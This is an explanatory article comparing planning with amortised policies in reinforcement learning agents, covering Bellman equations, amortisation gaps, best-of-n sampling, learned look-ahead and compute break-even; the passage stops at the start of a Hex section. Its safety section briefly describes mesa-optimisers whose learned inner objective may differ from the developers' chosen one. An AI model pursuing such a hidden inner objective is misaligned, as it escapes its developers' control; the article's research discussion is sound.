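# Efficiency and generality in learned agents: amortised inference, specialisation and the no-free-lunch theorems

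## Agents, policies, planning and reward

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate web browsers are all agents. An agent can plan each time it has to decide, working out what each available action would lead to and picking the best. Alternatively, its designers can train a function beforehand that takes a situation as input and returns an action straight away. Researchers call this amortisation because it spreads the computation used in training over many later decisions.

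The choice of route affects how much computation an agent needs. It also affects the agent's generality, meaning the range of tasks it handles well, because a function trained for one goal may be of little use for another. In arguments about generality, people often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results according to which no learning or search method beats all others over every possible problem. Discussing these topics requires a few definitions, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour using numerical rewards.

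### A robot in a corridor

As an example, suppose a robot starts in cell 3, the middle of a corridor of seven cells numbered 0 to 6. At each step it moves one cell left or right. The episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the robot enters cell 0 or cell 6.

The *state* is the information about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. In the corridor, it is the number of the robot's cell. An *action* is one of the options open to the agent, here moving left or right. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next that follows an action. Transitions can involve chance, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The corridor involves no chance, so moving left from cell 3 leads to cell 2 with probability 1.

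None of this gives the robot anything to aim at. That is the job of the *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ (an average, where chance plays a part) and so defines the task. Consider two reward functions for the same corridor:

- Reward A pays 1 for entering cell 0 and nothing for any other move.
- Reward B pays 1 for entering cell 6 and nothing for any other move.

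A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor (explained below). *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same five components. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. This is true of the corridor, but for many real agents it holds only if the state is defined broadly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from several different places. Such an agent has to use its memory of past observations in place of the state.

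### Return, policy and value

An agent that cared only about its next reward would be helpless in cell 3, where neither move pays anything. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next move, $r_1$ the reward for the one after, and so on. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and in the corridor it is 0.9. A reward of 1 is therefore worth 1 if it comes with the next move, 0.9 one move later and 0.81 two moves later. Murphy mentions that a discount factor of 0.9 can be read as a 10% chance at every step that the process ends before the next one.

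Murphy illustrates the effect of the discount factor with an even smaller corridor of three cells between two ends, one of which gives a reward. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last move before the reward has any value, so an agent further away gets no guidance. With $\gamma = 1$, delay does not reduce the reward's value, so a step in the wrong direction is worth as much as a step in the right one, as long as the agent can still turn round. A factor of 0.9 favours the shortest route, which is usually what the designer intended.

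A *policy*, written $\pi$ (pi), is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always go left" is a policy for the corridor, and so is "toss a coin at every cell". The *state value* $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return an agent gets if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Under reward A, cell 3 has a value of 0.81 for the robot that always goes left, about 0.26 for the robot that tosses a coin, and 0 for the robot that always goes right. A value therefore depends on the state, the policy and the reward function.

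The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever the policy $\pi$ would have chosen there, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An agent can choose between the actions available in a state by comparing their action values.

An *optimal policy* has, in every state, a value at least as high as that of any other policy. A decision process with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. Several policies can be optimal, but they all share the same values, written $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

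### The Bellman equation

To find $V^*$ by brute force, one could list every policy and compute the value of each. The number of policies grows far too fast for that: with two actions, five cells already allow 32 deterministic policies, and fifty cells about a million billion. The mathematician Richard Bellman popularised a much better way in the 1950s. It uses the fact that the best return from a state consists of one reward plus the best return from wherever the agent lands:

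$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The left side is the value of state $s$ under optimal behaviour. On the right, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now. The sum adds up the optimal values of all possible next states $s'$, each weighted by its probability. The factor $\gamma$ discounts that sum because it lies one step in the future. The operator $\max_a$ selects the highest result across all available actions. A state in which the episode has ended has value 0, since no more rewards follow.

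This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. There is a similar equation for the value of any fixed policy, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives the optimal version from it by putting a maximum over actions where the fixed-policy version averages over the actions that the policy would take. With action values the equation becomes

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

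where $a'$ is the action that the agent takes next, in state $s'$. With a discount factor below 1, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the only functions that satisfy these equations in every state. Anyone who finds a solution has therefore found the optimal values, by whatever method.

### Finding the move by looking ahead

Suppose the robot has a *world model*, a description of how actions change the state. Its programmer may have written the model by hand, or the robot may have learned it from records of earlier moves. In the corridor's model, left subtracts 1 from the cell number, right adds 1, and the robot stops at 0 and 6. A *planner* uses such a model at decision time to search over possible futures, scores them with the reward function, and picks an action.

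Under reward A, a planner in cell 3 that looks three moves ahead has eight sequences to consider. Left-left-left passes through cells 2 and 1 and enters cell 0 on the third move. Its return is

$$0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$$

Right-right-right ends in cell 6, where reward A is zero. The other six sequences leave the robot in cell 2 or cell 4 with no reward yet. A deeper search would not change the choice, because any other route to cell 0 takes at least five moves and returns at most $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. So the best first move is left, and the value of cell 3 is 0.81.

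The robot usually makes only this first move, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. Replanning wastes computation in a corridor where every move goes as predicted, but it helps when outcomes are partly random or the model is slightly wrong, because each new search starts from the robot's actual state.

Looking ahead is difficult because the search grows quickly with depth. In an endless corridor, the number of possible sequences would double with every further move, from 8 at a depth of three to more than a million at a depth of twenty. The search grows even faster when outcomes are random, because each action can lead to several next states. According to Murphy, a full search to depth $d$ requires computation on the order of $(|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|)^d$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. Practical planners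 therefore search only part of the tree, or stop at a modest depth and use an estimate of $V$ for the states reached there.

### Finding the move in a table

The other robot does its computation before it enters the corridor. One standard procedure, *value iteration*, starts by guessing a value of 0 for every cell, then applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to all cells in repeated sweeps. Under reward A, the first sweep gives cell 1 a value of 1, because moving left from there earns the reward. The second sweep gives cell 2 a value of 0.9, the third gives cell 3 a value of 0.81, and the fifth reaches cell 5. A sixth sweep changes nothing, so the equation holds for every cell and the values are optimal. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values also converge to the optimal ones in larger problems.

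The finished table for reward A looks like this (rounded to three decimals):

| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ for left | $Q^*$ for right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | left |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | left |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | left |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.590 | left |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 | left |

In cell 3 the robot goes to the third row, finds "left", and moves. The value is 0.81, as before.

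If the robot stores only the last column, it has a policy and can act at once, but it has no numbers for comparing moves. If it stores the two $Q^*$ columns, it compares two numbers and takes the move with the higher one. If it stores only the $V^*$ column, it still needs the world model and the reward function, because it has to work out where each move leads before it can look up that cell's value. For cell 3, this is a search of depth one that compares $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for left with $0.9 \times 0.729 \approx 0.656$ for right.

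Value iteration runs before the robot acts, so it is not planning in the sense used above, which requires searching during the run, though some authors call it planning because it uses a world model. An agent can also fill in the table by trial and error, without a world model. In *Q-learning*, for instance, after every move the robot shifts its stored $Q(s,a)$ a small way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new cell. If it steps left from cell 2 to cell 1 and the table already holds a 1 for left in cell 1, the entry for left in cell 2 moves a little towards 0.9. After enough moves in all the cells, with the shifts growing smaller over time, the table settles on the same numbers as value iteration.

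### When the table would be too large

A table with five rows is easy to store and fill, but a robot arm with ten joints, each of which can take 100 positions, has $10^{20}$ states, and no computer can store or fill a table that long. Engineers instead use a *function approximator*, a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes a description of the state and returns an estimate of $V$ or $Q$, or an action directly. The most common kind today is the *neural network*, which passes its input through layers of simple calculations and can have from a few thousand to many billions of parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step so that the estimates come closer to satisfying the Bellman equation or the actions earn a higher return.

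An approximator has far fewer parameters than there are states, so it cannot treat every state separately. Adjusting its output for one state also changes its output for similar states. A network can therefore return a sensible action in a state that never came up in training, whereas a table has no learned entry for that state. This sharing can also cause errors, because states that the network represents similarly may require different actions.

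Both robots in the corridor go left and assign cell 3 a value of 0.81, but they do their computation at different times. *Training* is everything that happens before use, and the robot with the table did nearly all of its work then. It made five sweeps over five cells with two actions each, which took 50 small calculations, plus 10 more to confirm that nothing changed. *Run time* is the period of use, and computation in that period is also called test-time or inference compute. In cell 3 the planner had to work out 14 transitions at run time to cover its eight sequences, and it must search again in cell 2, whereas the robot with the table reads one entry each time.

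Suppose the robots' owner replaces reward A with reward B but leaves the corridor unchanged. What must the planner redo, and what must the robot with the table redo?

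## Amortised optimisation and how it differs from planning

The planner's world model still describes the corridor correctly, so it only has to score the same eight sequences with reward B, and it moves right. The robot with the table keeps walking left until somebody reruns value iteration, because every number in the table depends on reward A and the robot doesn't use a reward function while it moves.

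The two robots differ in whether they have access to the objective at run time. The general definition of amortised optimisation depends on the same difference.

### The definition

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts with a family of similar problems:

$$y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x)$$

The *context* $x$ is whatever varies from one problem to the next, and $y$ is a candidate solution. The *objective* $f(y;x)$ scores each candidate, and lower scores are better. The *solution map* $y^*$ takes each context to its best solution, or to one of the best if several tie. For an agent, the context is the state, the candidates are actions, and the objective is $-Q(x,y)$, which is negative because higher action values are better. In the corridor, the solution map is the last column of the table.

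Direct optimisation searches for a good solution $y$ for one context $x$ by evaluating the objective $f$ on candidates. Planning is the main case. Amortised optimisation learns a model $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, that predicts the best solution $y^*(x)$ from $x$. Amos's definition has six components: the objective, the set of possible solutions, the set of contexts, a probability distribution $p(x)$ over the contexts, the model and a training loss. The distribution matters as much as the objective because training does not ensure that the model is right about contexts that $p(x)$ leaves out.

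Amos restricts $y$ to continuous quantities, such as the torques at a robot's joints, because training usually relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in $y$ would change $f$. A discrete choice, such as left or right, can't be changed by a small amount. He adds that many reinforcement learning methods with discrete actions still fit the idea of amortised optimisation.

A planner also has a policy, since it gives an action in every state, so two agents can follow the same policy and differ only in how they compute it. Amortisation needs several problems that share parameters. If $p(x)$ contains a single context and the model is just an adjustable guess at $y$, training the model by gradient descent is the same calculation as solving that one problem by gradient descent.

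### Fully amortised and semi-amortised models

A *fully amortised* model maps the context to a solution without accessing $f$. The robot with the table is a very small example. A *semi-amortised* model does access $f$, usually over several rounds. A simple version learns where to start and then improves its guess by gradient descent:

$$\hat{y}^{\,t} = \hat{y}^{\,t-1} - \alpha \nabla_y f(\hat{y}^{\,t-1}; x)$$

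Here $t$ is the round number, $\nabla_y f$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The last guess is the output. Model-agnostic meta-learning, a method for training networks to adapt quickly to new tasks, has this form because it learns one starting point for all tasks and takes a few gradient steps on each new one.

Engineers can get something similar by training a fully amortised model and giving its prediction to an ordinary optimiser as a starting point, which they call warm-starting. The model is then trained to predict the solution without taking the optimiser's later steps into account. A semi-amortised model in Amos's strict sense is trained through those steps, so it can learn to predict starting points that are poor solutions but that gradient descent improves quickly. Amos cites a comparison in which training through the optimiser helped, but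 it also requires more computation, since the exact calculation involves second derivatives of $f$ at every round. The term semi-amortised is useful for both arrangements, because both combine a learned prediction with some optimisation at run time.

According to Amos, full amortisation works best when the solution varies predictably with the context, the solution contains at most several thousand numbers, and the range of contexts is not too large. It rarely solves problems that nobody could solve before. In most of the successes he reviews, a classical method could already solve a single instance, and the difficulty was having to solve similar instances repeatedly.

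### Training on solutions or on the objective

*Regression-based* training needs a stock of solved problems. It adjusts the parameters to minimise the average squared distance between the model's outputs and the known solutions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, \lVert y^*(x) - \hat{y}_\theta(x) \rVert^2$$

*Objective-based* training needs no solved problems. It scores the model's own outputs with the objective:

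$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x)$$

In both formulas, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over contexts drawn from $p(x)$.

Regression can fail when two actions are equally good. Suppose the corridor gave a reward of 1 at both ends, so that left and right were equally good in cell 3. If left is coded as −1 and right as +1, and half of the solved examples for cell 3 show each move, the output with the smallest average squared error is 0. The robot would then stand still and never get a reward. Squared error also doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. On a mountain road, steering half a metre too far towards the drop counts the same as steering half a metre too far towards the rock face.

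The objective-based loss avoids both problems, but it can leave the model at a local optimum, a solution better than those close to it but not the best overall. It also usually requires the gradient of $f$. Regression may be better when $f$ takes a lot of computation to evaluate and good solutions are already available.

Objective-based training evaluates $f$ throughout, but the resulting model can still be fully amortised because the definition concerns only what the finished model does. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) point out in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that a policy network that answers in one pass receives feedback from the objective only after it has produced its output, so it cannot adjust to a new objective by itself.

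### The amortisation gap

The term amortisation comes from research on inference, which means working out hidden causes from observations. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used "amortized inference" for methods that do computation in advance so that later queries are fast. Gershman and Goodman (2014) used the phrase in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, presented at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The trade-off applies naturally to psychology. A mind could answer any question by working it out afresh, but this would be slow. Reusing earlier inferences saves effort and introduces some bias.

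The best-known case in machine learning is the *variational autoencoder*. Its decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers, $z$, into an image. Inference means finding which values of $z$ probably produced a given image $x$. The exact answer usually can't be computed, so researchers approximate it with a simple distribution $q$, often a bell curve with an adjustable mean and variance for each hidden number. They choose the means and variances to maximise a score $\mathcal{L}[q]$, which is never higher than $\log p(x)$, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the image. Older methods ran this optimisation separately for every image. A variational autoencoder instead trains a second network, the encoder, to output the means and variances in a single pass.

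How much does the encoder lose? Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total shortfall in two:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's output and $q^*$ is the best distribution of the same simple form for that image. The approximation gap arises because the true posterior does not have this simple form. The *amortisation gap* is the loss from using one encoder for all images instead of optimising $q$ separately for each one.

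To find $q^*$, Cremer and colleagues discarded the encoder's output and optimised the mean and variance for one image at a time until the score stopped improving. This was slow enough that they used only 1,000 images from each of the two easier datasets and 100 from the hardest. With the bell-curve form they measured these gaps, in nats (units of natural logarithm):

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
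|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, simplified) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

A gap of 1.34 nats corresponds to a factor of about 3.8 in probability. On the photographs, amortisation accounts for more than 70% of the shortfall. These are training images, so the gap cannot come from unfamiliar data. A larger encoder reduced the gap, but only to 1.11 nats on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The comparison is complicated because the decoder trains together with the encoder and, as Cremer and colleagues found, adapts to whatever approximation is in use.

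Closing the gap on the training set may not be desirable. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalises worse, and that restricting the encoder can stop both networks from overfitting to accidents of the training set.

### From images to agents

Policy networks closely resemble these encoders. For a robot with continuous controls, the network typically takes a state and outputs the mean and variance of a distribution over actions. Marino and colleagues define the network's amortisation gap as its shortfall against the best policy of the same form. They plotted the objective for one state of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the network's output was far from the best setting. The gap in the objective was fairly small, though, and had only a minor effect on test performance. The gap did more harm during training, when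 the agent failed to try the most valuable actions and so collected less useful data.

Marino and colleagues propose a semi-amortised remedy, in which the network repeatedly takes its current guess and the gradient of the objective and outputs a better guess. However, an agent's $Q$ is normally a learned estimate with errors, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to choose actions whose values the estimate exaggerates, which can make the agent perform worse. Marino and colleagues had to penalise uncertain estimates more heavily to keep training stable.

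Millidge and colleagues use the same distinction to sort reinforcement learning algorithms, under the name *iterative* for direct optimisation. They cross it with whether the algorithm works out a policy for single steps or a whole sequence of actions:

| | Single-step policy | Sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | iLQR, which simplifies the task around the current state and solves the simpler version | cross-entropy method, which samples sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them |
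| Amortised | policy gradients, Q-learning, soft actor-critic | no classic algorithm |

The empty corner would hold networks that map a state directly to a series of actions. Millidge and colleagues compare this to the fixed action patterns of animals, which run to completion once triggered. Such an agent would output a plan without planning, because it would not search at run time. They also suggest combining the rows, so that an agent could use the amortised answer by default and reserve search, which takes more computation, for states where that answer is likely to be poor.

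### Four things that amortisation is not

"Amortised" describes what a method does at run time, whereas *model-free* means that it learns without a world model. People often treat the terms as synonyms, and Millidge and colleagues observe that amortised methods are usually model-free, while iterative ones usually plan with a model. But some amortised methods do use a world model. Value iteration uses one to produce an amortised policy, and PILCO, a robot-learning method that Amos reviews, fits one to data and uses it to train a policy that then acts without search. Conversely, QT-Opt, a system for robotic grasping, learns $Q$ without a world model but searches at run time for the action with the highest $Q$.

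A *habit* is a response that a familiar situation triggers regardless of the present goal, as when a driver heading to a new address takes the usual motorway exit. The robot with the table behaves much like that driver. However, a designer can also train a network that receives the destination as an input. Such a network could take the correct exit without searching, so its behaviour would be amortised but not habitual.

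A *memorised lookup*, such as a chess player's book of openings, returns only stored answers and has none for a position outside the book. Most amortised models are function approximators and can generalise to new contexts, so the corridor table, which has a separate entry for every context, is a limiting case.

*Imitation* is the hardest one to separate. Behavioural cloning trains a network to reproduce an expert's action in each state, and its loss is exactly the regression loss above. If the expert is a planner, the result is an amortised version of that planner. The comparison is less clear with a human expert because, as Amos points out, behavioural cloning assumes no knowledge of the expert's objective. The network learns what the expert does, including mistakes, and the label "amortised optimisation" fits only if the expert was optimising something. The same doubt applies on a much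 larger scale to language models trained to predict text, since no single objective explains why people wrote all of it.

### Best-of-n sampling and chains of thought

A reward model is a network trained to score a language model's answers, typically using human judgements. Developers can use the same reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model until a single answer tends to score well, and can then run it without the reward model.

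If the prompt is the context and the negative of the reward model's score is the objective to minimise, reinforcement learning produces a fully amortised model. Best-of-n is semi-amortised because it evaluates the objective at run time, but only on candidates from a trained model. If the developers switch to a different reward model, best-of-n uses it from the next prompt onwards, while the model trained with reinforcement learning needs more training.

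However, best-of-n is unlikely to find a good answer if the language model very rarely writes one. If one sample is good enough with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples include at least one good answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $n = 100$, this is about 63% when $p = 1\%$ and about 0.01% when $p$ is one in a million. No reward model can select an answer that the language model never wrote. Developers can also train the language model on the selected answers, which amortises the search by regression.

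A *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, is harder to classify. It uses extra computation at run time, but that alone does not make it optimisation. A model that writes out a learned procedure, such as long multiplication, also takes many steps without searching. If the text lists several approaches, checks each against the requirements and drops the weak ones, the model is searching. Each word still comes from a fixed pass through the network, so producing a single word is amortised even when the text as a whole carries out a search.

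The classification also depends on whether the objective comes from outside the model or was learned by it. A model that writes a computer program and can run tests on it can search directly for a program that passes them. If the task is to write a graceful essay, the model's own learned sense of grace may be the only objective available during the search.

### Search inside a trained network

Search might also happen within the network, where no text reveals it. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search, but the network can also propose a move by itself in one pass. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network keeps separate internal information for each square of the board. In certain positions, interfering with the information at the square of a later move disrupted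 the choice of the present move unusually strongly. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier trained on its internal numbers predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. So the network represents some future moves and uses them. This is less than a tree search, which compares many lines, and the evidence comes from selected positions.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to a full search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make the level unsolvable. The network is recurrent (it feeds its internal state back into itself) and learned without being given a world model. Its internal state contained plans for the agent's future path and the boxes' movements, and editing those plans changed what the agent did. The plans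 formed in a way that resembled a search running forwards and backwards at once. They emerged during training together with an ability to benefit from extra computation at run time.

The Sokoban network is still fully amortised by Amos's definition, because nobody supplies it with a reward function at run time. Its internal search uses some stand-in for the reward function, learned during training and stored in its parameters. If the developers change the reward function, they have to retrain the network like any other policy. But it may handle an unfamiliar level much better than a store of learned responses would. AI safety researchers call a learned system that runs its own search towards an objective a *mesa-optimiser*, and they worry that this inner objective may differ from the one its developers chose.

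It is unclear how much search a network can contain. A network without recurrence has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass, and a large search tree is unlikely to fit. But nobody knows the minimum architecture that search requires, and a language model that reads its own output can take more steps in later passes. Purposeful behaviour is weak evidence of whether a network searches, since a large enough collection of learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour. Experiments that edit a network's internal plans provide better evidence.

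### Unlimited computation and safety

With unlimited computation, a planner with a correct world model would find the best action under its reward function, however strange that action was. An amortised model fitted to a fixed set of solutions would instead converge on the best possible prediction of what such solutions look like. For example, if someone asks a model trained on today's internet for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves some open problem, the ideal prediction is what people today would write under that title, and more computation only makes the imitation more exact.

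This difference is the basis for an argument that amortised agents are safer. As a planner's computation grows, its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, so its safety depends almost entirely on the reward function. An amortised agent should stay near its training data, so developers can also influence its behaviour through the data. Its abilities should grow gradually, because it needs a lot of data to improve. If the data contain little unsafe behaviour, better training should also make the agent safer by reducing the errors it makes when it generalises.

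This argument is reasonable for models trained on a fixed set of human solutions, but much weaker for reinforcement learning, where developers can use computation to generate new training data. An agent that explores widely enough will find the strange, high-scoring actions that a planner would find, and will learn to repeat them. Removing the dangerous actions from so much experience could be as hard as removing them from a planner's search.

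Amos's objective-based loss makes the objection precise. If the model can represent any function, minimising the average of $f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);x)$ means minimising $f$ separately in every context that $p(x)$ covers. The model then outputs $y^*(x)$ in each of them, as direct optimisation does. With perfect training, the two kinds of agent can therefore differ only in contexts outside the training distribution.

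An amortised agent is hardest to predict in unfamiliar situations. Scaling laws, which relate a network's average error to its size and the amount of data, describe performance on data like the training data. They can't be fitted to cover all unfamiliar situations, because nobody can list those beforehand. An internal search would make the agent even harder to predict, because it could lead the agent to actions unlike anything in the data.

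Developers can replace a planner's reward function without retraining the planner, but a fully amortised policy has no separate reward function to replace. Amos also notes that in safety-critical uses, the value estimate may correctly reflect a danger while the policy fails to optimise that estimate. When a solution takes little compute to check, he suggests scoring each prediction and passing the poor ones to a slower optimiser. The policy then becomes part of a semi-amortised system, as in AlphaZero-style game players, and the check still depends on the objective being accurate.

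## When learning a policy costs less than planning each time

In the corridor, using the table takes less total computation than planning by the end of the robot's second walk. Filling and checking the table took 60 small calculations. The planner calculates 14 transitions in cell 3, 12 in cell 2 and 8 in cell 1, so each walk to cell 0 takes 34 calculations. If reading a table entry counts as one calculation, two walks take 68 calculations with the planner and 66 with the table, including training. Every later walk with the table saves another 31.

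The saving depends on three conditions. First, problems of the same kind must recur. A robot that walked the corridor only once would never save enough computation to make up for the 60 calculations. Second, the problems' solutions must share structure, so that work on one helps with others. In the corridor, the value of cell 1 helps determine the value of every cell to its right. Third, evaluating the learned function once must take less computation than a single search. This is usually true because the computation a search needs grows so fast.

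### Why search is expensive

If an agent has $b$ actions at each step, a planner that looks $d$ steps ahead has about $b^d$ positions to consider. A game with 30 legal moves in a typical position has 27,000 continuations three moves long and 729 million six moves long.

When outcomes are random, the computation needed for a full search also grows with the number of states. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) proved that a planner can avoid this growth. Their planner needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The planner calls the simulator $C$ times for each of the $k$ actions in the present state. It repeats this from every sampled state down to a depth $H$, where it assigns a value of 0. Then it works back up the tree, averaging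 over the $C$ samples for each action and taking the best action at each state.

One decision takes on the order of $(kC)^H$ steps of computation, and neither $C$ nor $H$ depends on the number of states. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, which a sample can estimate well even if it misses nearly all of those states. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

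Planning still takes a lot of computation. Suppose there are two actions, the discount factor is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner's value must be within 0.1 of the optimum. The formulas of Kearns and colleagues then give a depth of about 100 and more than eight trillion samples per action at every node, so the bound on the running time has over 1,300 digits. A practical planner would give up the guarantee and sample far less.

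Kearns and colleagues also suggest ways to save computation:

- The planner can sample less at deeper levels, where discounting shrinks the effect of errors. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root.
- It can merge nodes that stand for the same state. In the corridor, this would leave at most five cells to consider at any depth.
- It can use an estimate of the value function in place of the zeros at the bottom of the tree, as many practical planners do.

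None of these removes the exponential growth in general. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every state has two actions and one randomly chosen leaf carries a reward. The simulator returns zero everywhere else, so a planner cannot narrow its search and needs on the order of $2^H$ calls to find the leaf. With a tolerance of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 makes $H$ about 22, which requires about four million calls. A discount factor of 0.99 makes $H$ about 229, which requires close to $10^{69}$ calls.

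This result also applies to training, because the leaf still has to be found. But it only has to be found once, and a policy that stores the path can then follow it in $H$ steps every time. If the reward moved to a new random leaf for every episode, the stored path would be useless.

### The break-even number

Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be the cost of training, $c_{\text{plan}}$ the cost of planning once and $c_{\text{policy}}$ the cost of using the policy once, all in the same unit. After $n$ uses, planning has cost $n\,c_{\text{plan}}$ and the policy has cost $C_{\text{train}} + n\,c_{\text{policy}}$. The two are equal at

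$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{plan}} - c_{\text{policy}}}$$

This is the break-even number. If the policy costs as much per use as planning does, or more, there is no break-even point.

Amos timed a trained encoder against optimisation from scratch, using a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. The encoder processed a batch of 1,024 images in 0.4 milliseconds. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, took 2,000 steps and about 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality on the same batch. Amos reports a 25,000-fold speed-up (his rounded timings give 20,000).

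Suppose training took one hour. This is an assumption made for the example, not a measurement. Then

$$n^* = \frac{3600}{8 - 0.0004} \approx 450 \text{ batches}$$

or about 460,000 images, which is fewer than eight passes through the 60,000 training images in the MNIST dataset. Training an autoencoder requires an inference for every image in every pass, so the encoder can repay its cost before anyone uses the finished system. Over a million batches, the optimiser would need about 93 days for this step and the encoder less than seven minutes.

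Once the policy is much faster than the search, the break-even number depends almost entirely on how long training takes compared with a single search. An encoder 100 times slower, at 40 milliseconds a batch, would raise the break-even number only from 450 to 452, whereas doubling the training time would double it.

For a simulated humanoid with 17 joint torques, Amos found that a trained policy was about 1,000 times faster than optimising a learned action value from scratch, and about 700 times faster than optimising over a three-step look-ahead. These ratios probably overstate the policy's advantage, because the optimiser started again at every state, while a real robot's planner can start from its previous plan. Reusing the previous plan lowers $c_{\text{plan}}$ and so raises the break-even number.

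The formula also holds only if both methods give equally good answers. If the policy's answers are worse by $\ell$ per use, measured in the same unit, the denominator becomes $c_{\text{plan}} - c_{\text{policy}} - \ell$, so a small loss on each decision can cancel the whole saving.

Speed can justify training a policy even below the break-even number. Training happens before the policy is needed, but a robot that is about to fall cannot take a second to choose its next torque. Amos writes that reinforcement learning researchers almost always amortise control problems, partly because policies need to run quickly.

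### Where the premises fail

Training a policy saves computation only if the policy is used enough times before the task changes. An engineer who plans the route of a single space probe has one problem to solve, so training a policy for it would take more computation than planning the route directly. If the owner of the corridor robot swaps reward A for reward B after one walk, the count of uses starts again from zero, unless the policy covers several reward functions, which takes more computation to train.

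Some problems recur constantly but have nothing in common that a network could learn. Finding one randomly generated encryption key by trial doesn't help find the next, so a network trained on a million solved cases would do no better on a new key than an untrained one.

A small search can use less computation than a large network. The planner in the corridor computes 14 transitions, while one pass through a network with a million parameters takes about a million multiplications. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that an ordinary program can search them all, using far less computation than asking a language model for each move.

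If a planner solves $m$ problems to produce training data for regression, using its usual amount of compute $c_{\text{plan}}$ on each, then $C_{\text{train}}$ is at least $m\,c_{\text{plan}}$ and the break-even number must be greater than $m$. A policy trained on a million searched positions therefore has to choose more than a million moves before it saves any compute. This matters for datasets such as ChessBench, for which a conventional chess engine evaluated a huge number of positions. The bound does not apply if the solutions already exist for another reason. For example, the owner of a planner in daily use can store its solutions and train a policy on them later.

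### Trading training for search in Hex

Many systems combine planning with a learned policy, although the break-even formula treats them as alternatives. Developers of these systems can train a network a little more and search a little less. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search the extra training replaces in the game of Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

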